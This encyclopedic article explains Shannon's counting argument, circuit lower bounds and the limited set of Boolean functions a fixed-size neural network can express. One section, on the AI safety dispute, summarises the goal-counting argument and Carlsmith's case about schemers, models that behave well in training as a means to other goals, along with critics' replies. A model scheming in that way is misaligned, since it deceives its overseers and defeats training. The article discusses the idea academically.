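# Shannon's counting argument and the small fraction of functions a fixed-size neural network can express

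## Functions, circuits and the dispute over possible goals

Shannon's counting argument is a result in circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how large a circuit a computation needs. The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave it in 1949. He compared the number of functions that assign a yes or no to every string of n bits with the number of circuits of a given size. There are so many more functions than small circuits that almost every function needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with n. The argument requires no knowledge of any particular function, and it applies to anything with a finite description, including neural networks. A network with a fixed number of parameters, each stored in a fixed number of bits, can compute only a tiny fraction of the yes-or-no functions on its inputs once n is large enough. The result bears on a dispute in AI safety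 over which goals a trained system could end up with.

### Boolean functions

A Boolean function is a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every string of n input bits. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the whole rule fits in a truth table, which lists every possible input with the answer beside it. This is the table for XOR ("exclusive or"), which answers 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

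| a | b | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mathematically, the table is the function. "The inputs differ" and "the inputs add up to an odd number" are two descriptions of the same function, because they give the same answer in every row. If the rows always come in the same order, the answer column alone identifies the function, so XOR can be written as the string 0110.

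Each extra input bit doubles the number of rows in a function's truth table, so a function of n bits has 2^n rows. The output in each row can be 0 or 1, whatever the other rows hold, so the number of possible functions is one factor of 2 for each row multiplied together, or 2^(2^n).

A truth table with two inputs has four rows, so there are 16 possible functions. Two always output the same value. Four copy or reverse a single input. Four output 1 in exactly one row, including AND, and four output 1 in exactly three rows, including OR. The remaining two are XOR and its opposite, XNOR, which outputs 1 when the inputs match.

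The numbers do not stay small for long.

| Input bits n | Rows in the truth table | Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

Each additional input bit squares the number of functions, because a function of n + 1 bits consists of two independently chosen functions of n bits, one for when the new bit is 0 and one for when it is 1.

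Almost any property of a finite object can take this form. If the numbers from 0 to 15 are written in binary, "is it prime?" becomes a function of four bits, with the answer column 0011010100010100. It is one of the 65,536 functions of four bits, and most of the others match no property that anyone has had reason to name. Similarly, six bits can record which of the six possible pairs among four people know each other. "Does a chain of acquaintance link everyone?" is then a function of those six bits, and the answer is yes in 38 of its 64 rows.

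### Gates and circuits

A circuit provides a method for working out the answers that a truth table only lists. It is built from gates, each of which takes in one or two bits and puts out one. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses a single bit. Two electrical switches in a row act as an AND gate, because they pass current only when both are closed. Two switches side by side act as an OR gate, because they pass current when either is closed.

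A circuit is an arrangement of gates in which signals run one way, from the inputs to the output. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Complexity Theory*, define it as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points and arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. The points without incoming arrows are the inputs, and each gate is labeled AND, OR or NOT. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates.

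For XOR, Nisan and Schocken (2005), in *Elements of Computing Systems*, give the circuit

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

which has five gates: two NOTs, two ANDs and an OR. On the input a = 1, b = 0, the left-hand AND receives 1 and 1 and outputs 1, the right-hand AND receives 0 and 0 and outputs 0, and the OR turns these into the correct answer, 1. A thriftier circuit computes the same function:

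(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

This circuit computes XOR with four gates, and no circuit with three gates can. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and a function's circuit complexity is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it, so the circuit complexity of XOR is 4. Every function can be computed by many different circuits, most of which use more gates than necessary.

These figures depend on which gates are allowed. The University of Waterloo's course notes *Boolean Circuits* allow AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and some authors allow a gate for each of the 16 two-bit functions, in which case XOR has complexity 1. The choice hardly matters for Shannon's argument. Any two-input gate can be built from at most four AND, OR and NOT gates, so allowing the other two-input gates shrinks a circuit by at most a factor of four.

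Every Boolean function has a circuit that can be built directly from its truth table. For each row with the answer 1, a group of gates outputs 1 for that row only, and a chain of ORs joins the groups. With n inputs there may be close to 2^n such rows, so this method can require roughly n × 2^n gates, or about 21 million for n = 20. A clever designer can use far fewer gates for XOR or primality. Shannon settled whether the same is true for a typical function.

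### Neural networks, parameter budgets and expressible sets

A neural network is also a computation with a fixed layout, but it has adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest kind of unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A unit with two inputs has three parameters, the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold t. With both weights at 1, the unit computes AND if the threshold is 2 and OR if the threshold is 1.

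No choice of weights w1 and w2 and threshold t makes the unit compute XOR. On the input 00 the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t must be greater than 0. On 10 and 01 the output must be 1, so w1 and w2 must each be at least t. But then the total on 11 is at least 2t, which is more than t since t is positive, so the unit outputs 1 where XOR requires 0. A similar argument rules out XNOR. The unit can compute the other 14 functions of two bits.

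Three units together can compute XOR, which a single unit cannot. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and both feed their outputs into a third unit with weights 1 and −1 and threshold 1. The third unit outputs 1 when the OR holds and the AND does not, which is XOR. This network has nine parameters. Changing the third unit's weights to 0 and 1 makes the network compute AND instead, with the same connections. Each of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs can be computed by some setting of the nine parameters.

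Large networks work the same way but have billions of parameters, a wider range of operations, and smoother rules in place of the sharp threshold. Their designers choose the layout, or architecture, before training starts, and ordinary training does not change it. Training sets the parameters, usually by gradient descent. A program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the network's error on some examples, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

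A digital computer stores the inputs and outputs of such a network as bits, whatever they represent. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots is a string of 100 bits. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If the list had 65,536 entries, each token would take 16 bits and a passage of 1,000 tokens would take 16,000. Shorter passages can be filled out with a blank token to keep n the same. A spam filter that produces a score becomes a Boolean function once someone sets the score above which a message counts as spam. A language model's most likely next token, in the 16-bit code, is given by 16 Boolean functions, one for each bit. If the model picks its tokens partly at random, the random bits can be added to the input.

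A fixed circuit of gates can do each addition and multiplication inside a neural network, because the numbers have a fixed length. A trained network on a digital machine is therefore itself a Boolean circuit, though a very large one.

Denker, Wittner and Cooper (1987), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, suggested picturing a huge number of copies of one network, each with different weights, sorted into bins by the Boolean function they compute. For n input bits and a single output bit, there are 2^(2^n) bins. The functions whose bins contain at least one copy make up the architecture's *expressible set*, which is all the functions it can compute under some setting of its weights.

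If a network has P parameters and each takes b bits to store, then bP bits completely describe any setting of the parameters. There are 2^(bP) strings of that length, so the network has at most 2^(bP) different settings and, as Denker and colleagues point out, can express at most that many functions. The true number of functions is smaller, since different settings often compute the same one.

Suppose each of the single threshold unit's three parameters can take only the values −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each parameter then takes two bits, so the parameter budget is 3 × 2 = 6 bits, which gives 2^6 = 64 possible settings. These settings compute only 14 of the 16 possible functions. The budget is large enough to cover all 16, but the architecture excludes the other two. For larger n, the budget can become the limit. An arbitrary function of 20 bits takes 1,048,576 bits to write down, one for each row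 of its table, so a network with a smaller budget cannot have a setting for every such function, whatever its architecture.

### Why the size of the space matters to alignment

Alignment researchers study how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Training tests a system on a sample of situations, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour on that sample. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may care about red barns, or it may value smooth arm movements or approving looks. This example comes from *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people go on to argue that, without a strong reason to expect otherwise, a trained system will probably have a bad goal, because only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible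 goals are compatible with human survival. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states this goal-counting argument in much the same terms before questioning it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) makes a related argument about schemers, models that behave well in training as a means to some other goal. It argues that a very wide variety of goals would give a model reason to scheme, while the other goals that fit good training performance are much more specific.

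Nora Belrose objected, in an exchange on the Alignment Forum, that reasoning from the number of possible bad goals borrows from Solomonoff induction, an idealised and physically impossible method of learning that considers every possible program, and then assumes that the conclusions hold for gradient descent. Gradient descent only adjusts the parameters of one computation, whose structure, size and running time are fixed. If no setting of those parameters can produce most of the programs imagined, she argued, the number of bad goals among them is no cause for alarm. Other objections depend less on size. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, also argues that the reachable part of the space is small, but because few learning processes work well and most of the available training data is human text. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments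 provide no evidence for AI doom*, mainly attack the step from "more numerous" to "more probable". They accept that networks can express functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else.

The two sides may not mean the same space. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky considered the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. A network with 62.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each has exactly a trillion bits of parameters. A limit like that excludes nearly every Boolean function on the network's inputs but still allows as many as 2^(1,000,000,000,000) different networks. So the question is whether a network's inability to express most functions is any evidence about the goal that training will give it. The answer depends on which functions the network can express, which of those training tends to reach, and whether the functions it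 can't express would have counted as goals.

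## Shannon's proof that almost all functions need enormous circuits

### Relays and formulas

Engineers in the 1940s built control circuits out of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) begins by dividing the theory of such circuits into analysis and synthesis. Analysis means working out what a given circuit does, which Shannon thought comparatively simple. Synthesis means finding a circuit, preferably the best one, that does what an engineer wants. Shannon considered this harder and more important in practice. He studied networks with two terminals, where the engineer chooses which relay settings should let current pass between the terminals. That choice defines a Boolean function with one input bit for each relay. An engineer looking for the best circuit would want to know how small a circuit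 for that function can be.

Riordan and Shannon had already found a partial answer in 1942, for formulas. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one place, so a result that is needed twice has to be computed twice. It corresponds to a relay network built only from series and parallel connections. *Boolean function complexity* (Saurabh, 2019) gives the proof. Any NOTs can be moved to the inputs, so a formula is a binary tree with t leaves, each holding an input bit, a negated input bit or a constant, and t − 1 joints, each holding an AND or an OR. There are at most 4^(t−1) shapes for the tree, 2^(t−1) ways to fill the joints and (2n + 2)^t ways to fill the leaves, which multiply to fewer than (16n + 16)^t formulas.

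Formulas with t leaves can express all 2^(2^n) functions only if t is at least 2^n / log(16n + 16). Logarithms here and below are base 2. For n = 20, this lower bound is about 125,000 leaves. For large n, it is close to 2^n / log n, and Oleg Lupanov showed in 1960 that formulas of roughly this size are enough for every function.

### The count for circuits

A circuit can send one gate's output to many others, so it may need far fewer gates than a formula. Shannon's 1949 paper covered circuits. His were made of relay contacts, but textbooks now give the proof for gates.

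Take a circuit with n inputs and s gates, where each gate can be any of the 16 two-input types, and number all the inputs and gates. To specify a gate, one gives its type and says where each of its two inputs comes from. There are 16 choices for the type and at most n + s for each source, which makes 16(n + s)^2 choices per gate. If the last gate is always the output, there are at most

(16(n + s)^2)^s

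circuits with s gates. This is an overcount. Some of the descriptions contain loops, so they are not circuits at all, and many of the others compute the same function. That does no harm, because the proof only needs an upper limit. The limit also covers smaller circuits, since anyone can pad a small circuit with idle gates.

Each circuit computes exactly one function, so if there are fewer circuits of size s than functions on n bits, some of those functions have no circuit of that size. There are at most 2^(s(4 + 2 log(n + s))) such circuits, and there are 2^(2^n) functions.

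Suppose n = 20 and s = 20,000. The logarithm of 20,020 is about 14.29, so each gate takes 4 + 28.58 = 32.58 bits to specify, and the whole circuit takes about 651,600 bits. There are therefore at most about 2^651,600 circuits, against 2^1,048,576 functions. The fraction of functions that have a circuit with 20,000 gates is below 2^−397,000, a decimal with more than 119,000 zeros after the point. A function chosen by flipping a coin for each of the 1,048,576 rows of its truth table is practically certain to be one that 20,000 gates cannot compute.

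For general n, try s = 2^n/(2n). Then log(n + s) is very close to n − log n − 1, and the exponent for the circuits works out at about

2^n × (1 − (log n − 1)/n).

This is less than 2^n, and the difference between the two exponents grows almost as fast as 2^n. So for large n, almost every function needs more than 2^n/(2n) gates. In *Lower bounds for Circuits and Turing Machines*, Rao (2024) uses a similar count with AND, OR and NOT gates to show that at most one function in 2^(2^(n−2)) has a circuit of size 2^n/(4n).

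The 2 in 2^n/(2n) comes from overcounting. The gates in a circuit can be numbered in s! ways. In a smallest circuit, no two gates compute the same thing, because otherwise one could be removed, so each numbering gives a different description of the same circuit. *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) and *DeMorgan Circuits and Formulas* (Rossman and Li, 2019) therefore divide the count by s!. In the example with 20 inputs and 20,000 gates, this reduces the limit from about 2^651,600 to about 2^394,700. The number of gates needed before there could be enough circuits for all the functions rises from about 31,000 to nearly 50,000.

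With that correction the bound becomes 2^n/n. In *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, Frandsen and Miltersen (2005) state Shannon's result that, for any ε > 0, the hardest function needs more than (1 − ε) × 2^n/n gates once n is large enough.

### A circuit for any function

Shannon also proved that every function of n bits has a circuit with fewer than 4 × 2^n/n gates, so even the hardest functions need at most about four times as many gates as a typical one. Lupanov removed the factor of four in 1958.

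It isn't obvious how to save so many gates on a function with no pattern. Rossman and Li build up to it in stages, starting from the row-by-row method. A better method splits the function on one input bit. If x is the bit, f1 is what remains of the function when x = 1, and f0 is what remains when x = 0, then

f = (x AND f1) OR (NOT x AND f0).

This takes three gates, if "NOT x AND f0" counts as one of the 16 gate types. Splitting f1 and f0 the same way until only constants remain takes 3 × (2^n − 1) gates in total.

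The last reduction in gates comes from reuse. Splitting a 20-bit function on 17 of its bits leaves 131,072 functions of three bits each. Only 256 different functions of three bits exist, so most of these are duplicates. A circuit can compute all 256 once, using fewer than 800 gates, and connect the matching output wherever a function appears. The splitting takes another 393,213 gates.

| Circuit for an arbitrary function | Gates in general | Gates for n = 20 |
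|---|---|---|
| Row by row | about n × 2^n | about 21 million |
| Splitting on every bit | 3 × (2^n − 1) | 3,145,725 |
| Splitting, then sharing the three-bit functions | about 3 × 2^n/8 | about 394,000 |

As n grows, the circuit is smaller if the splitting stops a little earlier, when about log n bits remain. The total number of gates is then a constant times 2^n/n. Only the wiring between the two parts of the circuit differs from one function to another, so the wiring holds all the information in the truth table.

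Lupanov removed the constant by arranging the truth table as a grid. About 2 log n of the input bits choose the row, and the rest choose the column. He cut the rows into blocks of nearly n rows each, so that each column crosses each block in a short strip of nearly n answers. Within a block, many columns have identical strips. The circuit groups these columns with a chain of OR gates, using about one gate per strip, and then looks up the right answer within the strip. Frandsen and Miltersen count the gates and find that, for large n, the lookup and the rest of the circuit need negligibly few compared with the OR gates. There are about 2^n/n strips, so the circuit has about 2^n/n gates, or one for every n answers in the truth table.

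Frandsen and Miltersen's proof of the lower bound shows why no method can do much better. They translate a circuit into a program for a simple machine that keeps its working results in a stack. One kind of instruction puts an input or an earlier result on top of the stack. The other takes the top two items off, combines them and puts the answer back. Each combination shortens the stack by one item, and the program must end with a single item, so a circuit with s gates becomes s combinations and s + 1 "put" instructions. Only the "put" instructions have to identify an input or an earlier result, which takes about log(n + s) bits, or close to n bits when s is near 2^n/n. Specifying a gate therefore takes about n bits, so a gate can account for only about n rows of an arbitrary truth table.

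This argument shows that the hardest function needs a circuit of size at least (2^n/n)(1 + log n/n), apart from a correction of order 1/n inside the brackets. Their analysis of Lupanov's circuit gives an upper bound with 3 log n/n in place of log n/n. Yamamoto (2011), in *A tighter lower bound on the circuit size of the hardest Boolean functions*, raised the term in the lower bound to 2 log n/n. He shortened the references by numbering only the gates whose output is used more than once, and he did not count different numberings of those gates separately. For n = 1,000, these bounds put the hardest function's circuit size between 2% and 3% above 2^n/n, ignoring the smaller corrections.

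The two bounds together also imply that raising the limit on circuit size always makes new functions computable, until the limit is large enough for every function. Beame proves that tripling the number of gates is enough to add new functions. Some of these functions depend on only the first few input bits and are about as hard to compute as any function of that many bits can be.

### Finding a hard function

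Shannon's proof doesn't identify a specific hard function. Williams (2018), in *The Hardest Functions and How to Find Them*, points out that it is easy to produce one with coin flips but unclear how to certify that the result is hard. A computer could find a hardest function of n bits by going through all of them, finding the smallest circuit for each, and keeping the one whose smallest circuit is largest, but for n = 20 there are 2^1,048,576 functions to go through.

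Complexity theorists would like to prove that specific functions are hard, largely because of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows only polynomially with input length. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that fast. A program that runs for t steps can be turned into a circuit with at most about t^2 gates. So proving that a function in NP needs circuits larger than every polynomial would show that P and NP are different.

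Williams describes how an upper bound on circuit size could also prove that P is not NP. If P equalled NP, a program could find a function that needs the largest circuit in time exponential in n, without going through every function. So it would be enough to show that every function computable in exponential time has a circuit even one gate smaller than the maximum.

For decades the proven lower bounds for explicit functions were tiny. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n gates in 1984, and nobody improved on it until Find and colleagues reached (3 + 1/86)n in 2016. *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (Li and Yang, 2021) raised the bound to about 3.1n, but it was still unknown whether any function in NP needs more than 10n gates. For n = 1,000, the 2021 bound is roughly 3,100 gates, while a typical function needs about 10^298. If the gates are restricted to AND, OR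 and NOT, the record was about 5n, according to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026).

The main method behind these results is gate elimination. The prover fixes one input bit to 0 or 1 and shows that this always makes at least a certain number of gates redundant. Removing them leaves a circuit for a similar function with fewer inputs, so the prover can repeat the step. If at least three gates are removed for each of n inputs, the original circuit must have had at least about 3n gates. The method is laborious because the prover has to consider every way the gates near the inputs might be connected.

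Progress became much faster in 2026. Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, record that Mishra and Santhanam reported a bound of about 3.5n. By November, *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cited a bound of about 4n. On November 24, OpenAI released a paper by one of its internal models that settled how fast matrices can be multiplied. As a step in that work, the model proved that a certain kind of network needs more than linear size to check whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI had not drawn attention to this step, and that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed its importance while reading the paper.

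The result carries over to ordinary circuits. Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) credits this application to Weis and states that some function in P needs at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates on N input bits, for some fixed η greater than 0. This answers the old question about 10n gates, since for long enough inputs the function needs more than any fixed multiple of N. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) confirmed OpenAI's part of the proof with the proof checker Lean and added a checked proof of the step from networks to circuits. Nobody has yet worked out a value for η. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) cites another OpenAI bound with a definite exponent, of order m√(log m) for infinitely many input lengths m. But that function is much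 less explicit, because it takes exponential time to compute even for a machine that can get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

These bounds are still far below 2^n/n. The bound for the list problem can't come close to that, because a circuit of only slightly more than linear size can solve the problem by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring items. For P versus NP, researchers would need to prove that some other function has a bound larger than every polynomial.

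They now have one in a related setting. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, which is a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the permanent, a standard quantity computed from an n-by-n table of numbers, needs circuits of this kind larger than every polynomial in n. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Zamir was more cautious and, according to Faisal, suggested that a chance he would have put at 1% the day before might now be 5%.

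### Natural proofs

Much stronger lower bounds are known for restricted circuits. Parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, takes only n − 1 XOR gates. But suppose a circuit may use only AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to each AND and OR, and has depth d, meaning a signal may pass through at most d of those gates. Johan Håstad proved in 1989 that parity then needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)), which for d = 3 is exponential in the square root of n. In 2026 OpenAI found an explicit function that needs even more gates at depth three. Chukhin soon improved the bound and extended it to every fixed depth of at least three, and Li and Zhong then improved it further.

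In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a reason why proofs like Håstad's had not led to similar results for unrestricted circuits. Such proofs usually rely on a property that easy functions lack, and show that the target function has it. Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if many functions have the property and a program can test for it reasonably fast, given the whole truth table. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist. These functions have small circuits, but no fast test can tell their truth tables from random ones. A natural proof against all small circuits would supply such a test, since many random tables would have the property and no pseudorandom function would. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that P and NP are different.

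Shannon's count fits this picture. Almost all functions have the property "has no small circuit", and easy functions lack it by definition, but there is no known fast way to test for it. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) describes further barriers of this sort, including Razborov's earlier proof that a method that worked for restricted circuits can't give bounds much above n^2 for general circuits.

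### Typical functions and useful functions

A typical function looks like a table filled in by coin flips. For n = 20, about half of its 1,048,576 answers will be 1, usually to within a thousand or so. The answers will follow no rule. Someone who has seen every row of the table except one knows nothing about the last answer, because exactly two functions fit the other rows, one with a 0 in the last row and one with a 1. The function may have no description much shorter than the table.

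Shannon's argument, applied to texts instead of circuits, shows that only a tiny fraction of functions can be described briefly. There are fewer than 2^8,001 texts of up to 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character. Even if each text defined a different function of 20 bits, almost none of the 2^1,048,576 such functions would have a definition that short.

A short description doesn't guarantee a small circuit, though. If the functions of n bits are listed in order of their answer columns, "the first function with the highest circuit complexity" describes exactly one of them, and no function of n bits needs a larger circuit.

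A fast program guarantees a reasonably small circuit. Beame cites a theorem of Fischer and Pippenger that any program that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit with at most a constant times T log T gates. For a program that takes a million steps on an input of 1,000 bits, T log T is about 20 million. Computers can run spam filters, chess programs and tests for prime numbers, so the circuits for these functions are tiny compared with the roughly 10^298 gates that a typical function of 1,000 bits requires.

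People may also care about functions that have no small circuits. Many scheduling and design problems are in NP, and if P and NP are different, some of them have no fast general solution. But unlike a typical function, these problems follow a rule, since a short program can solve them by trying every possible solution, though this may take impractically long.

Nearly all the functions that a limit on circuit size excludes are patternless tables that nobody could describe or would have a reason to want. The limit excludes them because there are so many of them. This doesn't show that any particular useful function is out of reach, and proving that for even one such function requires studying the function itself.

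## How many functions a network with a fixed parameter budget can express

### One threshold neuron

A single threshold unit, or neuron, can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits, but its share falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives the counts:

| Input bits | Functions one neuron can compute | All Boolean functions | Share |
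|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 7 in 8 |
| 3 | 104 | 256 | about 2 in 5 |
| 4 | 1,882 | 65,536 | about 1 in 35 |
| 5 | 94,572 | 4,294,967,296 | about 1 in 45,000 |
| 6 | 15,028,134 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 1 in 1.2 trillion |

The eight possible three-bit inputs are the corners of a cube, and the neuron's weights and threshold define a plane. The neuron outputs 1 on one side of the plane and 0 on the other, so it can compute only the functions whose 1s and 0s a plane can separate. With two input bits, the cube becomes a square and the plane becomes a line. XOR is 1 at two opposite corners of the square and 0 at the other two, and no line can separate the 1s from the 0s.

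To count the functions, it helps to hold the input fixed and let the weights and threshold vary. Each input then cuts the space of possible settings in two, with the settings that answer 1 on one side and those that answer 0 on the other. The 2^n inputs make 2^n cuts. Two settings in the same region give the same answer to every input, so there are as many functions as regions. For N inputs and K adjustable numbers, *Exploiting the equivalence between quantum neural networks and perceptrons* (2024) gives the standard formula for the largest possible number:

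2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + ... + C(N − 1, K − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A neuron with two input bits has N = 4 and K = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is exactly right. For three input bits it gives 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128, a little more than the true 104. The formula assumes that the inputs lie in no special arrangement, but the corners of a cube do, since the four corners of each face share a plane.

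For large n, one neuron with n inputs can compute about 2^(n^2) functions. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, cite proofs that the exponent always lies between n(n − 1)/2 and n^2, and that its ratio to n^2 approaches 1 as n grows. A neuron with 100 inputs can therefore compute at most 2^10,000 functions, while the number of functions of 100 bits is 2 to the power of about 1.3 × 10^30. Weights with on the order of n log n bits are always enough (*On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, 2022), so more precise weights would not increase the number of functions the neuron can compute.

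Richer inputs let a neuron compute more functions. If the neuron also receives the product of a and b, it can compute XOR by checking whether a + b − 2ab reaches 1. But the number of such products is limited too. *Exploiting the equivalence between quantum neural networks and perceptrons* considers a kind of quantum neural network that works like a single neuron with n^2 inputs calculated from the original n bits. For n = 20, the paper's bound is about 2^8,578 of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions.

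### The limit set by the parameter budget

Nobody has exact counts like these for large networks, but the parameter budget gives an upper limit for any architecture. A given architecture with P parameters of b bits each can express at most 2^(bP) functions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this the "discretization trick". A class of functions with d real-valued parameters is infinite in theory, but on a computer that stores each number in 64 bits it has at most 2^(64d) members.

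The argument uses no facts about how the network works, so it applies to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as well as to rows of threshold neurons. It also doesn't depend much on fixing a single architecture. Allowing a choice among a million architectures with the same parameter budget would raise the limit from 2^(bP) to about 2^(bP + 20).

A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has a parameter budget of 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can express at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) functions. An arbitrary function of n bits takes 2^n bits to write down. For n = 43 this is about 8.8 × 10^12 bits, which fits within the budget, so the counting argument doesn't rule out any functions. For n = 44 it is about 1.76 × 10^13 bits, which exceeds the budget, so the network can't express every function.

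At 44 input bits, the budget is only about 9% too small, but this shortfall is in the exponent, so the network can express at most one function in 2^(1.59 × 10^12). Written as a decimal, that fraction begins with about 479 billion zeros.

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a language model's input passes 44 bits at the third token. A two-token prompt has 34 bits and about 17 billion possible values, and the budget could hold more than 900 truth tables of that length. A three-token prompt has 51 bits and about 2.25 × 10^15 possible values, and the budget could hold 0.7% of one table. A network that could express every yes-or-no function of three tokens would need at least 141 trillion parameters of 16 bits. For four tokens, it would need at least 1.8 × 10^19 such parameters.

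| Parameters of 16 bits | Parameter budget in bits | Input length at which the count first excludes functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 34 bits |
| 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 44 bits |
| 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 54 bits |
| 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 64 bits |

Multiplying the number of parameters by a thousand adds only ten bits to the input length, which is less than one token.

Most strings of three tokens are nonsense that nobody would type, so we might care only about the network's answers on some smaller set of inputs. The same count applies: a set of m inputs has 2^m possible patterns of answers, and the network cannot produce all of them if m is greater than bP. The trillion-parameter network therefore cannot produce every pattern on a set of 17 trillion prompts. The count doesn't rule this out for 10 trillion, although the network might fail for other reasons.

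### Why the true number is smaller

The limit of 2^(bP) counts parameter settings, and many settings can compute the same function. *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* (2021) describes it as widely believed that large networks have no unique set of parameters for a given function. For example, doubling a threshold neuron's weights and its threshold doesn't change its output, because the total still reaches the threshold in the same cases. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's function unchanged. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are 0, its incoming weights make no difference. The three-neuron network that computes XOR has nine parameters, so if each can take four values, there are 2^18 = 262,144 settings but only 16 functions of two bits.

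In a large network, accounting for swapped neurons barely lowers the exponent of the count. A layer of 10,000 neurons can be ordered in about 2^118,000 ways. If each neuron receives 10,000 inputs through 16-bit weights, the layer's weights take up 1.6 billion bits, so dividing by the number of orders reduces the exponent by less than 0.01%.

In some architectures, every setting of the weights computes a different function, so the number of functions equals the limit of 2^(bP). One example is a neuron with a threshold of 0 and n weights that can only be 1 or −1. When only the third input bit is 1, the output depends only on the third weight, and the same holds for every other weight, so the 2^n settings compute 2^n different functions.

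A narrow layer can waste nearly all of a network's parameters. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, a layer of 4 threshold neurons, a layer of 1,000, and one output. It has 6,405 parameters, or 102,480 bits at 16 bits each. The layer of 4 can produce only 16 patterns, and the rest of the network can assign a yes or no to each pattern in at most 2^16 ways. The layer of 4 has 404 parameters, or 6,464 bits. The network can therefore express at most 2^6,464 × 2^16 = 2^6,480 functions, although its parameters have 2^102,480 possible settings.

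Baldi and Vershynin worked out how the shape of a network affects the number of functions in general. They define the *capacity* of an architecture as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute, and they studied layers of threshold neurons in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. If n1 is the number of inputs and n2 to nL are the sizes of the later layers, the capacity is roughly the sum of

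min(n1, ..., nk) × nk × n(k+1)

over all k from 1 to L − 1. "Roughly" means up to a constant factor, which doesn't depend on the sizes of the layers or how many there are. The sum is a true upper limit as long as every layer before the output has at least four neurons. The lower limit also requires that no layer be extremely narrow compared with the logarithm of later ones.

The upper limit comes from adding up the most each neuron can contribute. A neuron in layer k + 1 has nk inputs. If the narrowest layer up to and including layer k has r neurons, at most 2^r different patterns can reach that neuron. It can compute at most 2^(r × nk) functions of those patterns, so each of the n(k+1) neurons in layer k + 1 contributes at most r × nk bits.

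Proving that networks come near this limit is harder, because two different hidden layers might produce the same final output. For a network with one hidden layer, Baldi and Vershynin use a few of the input bits to select which hidden neuron's value passes through to the output. Changing any hidden neuron's function then changes the output for some input.

By this formula, a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output has a capacity of at most 10,000,000 + 100,000 bits, or 100 bits for each of its about 101,000 weights. In general, a network of this kind has at most n1 bits of capacity per weight, however precise the weights are. If each weight has only 16 bits, the parameter budget of about 1.6 million bits is the stricter limit.

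The formula also implies that extra depth can reduce the number of functions. If N neurons are divided equally into L layers, the capacity is roughly N^3/L^2, so doubling the number of layers cuts the capacity to about a quarter. Baldi and Vershynin argue that deep networks compute fewer functions than shallow ones, but that those functions are more regular.

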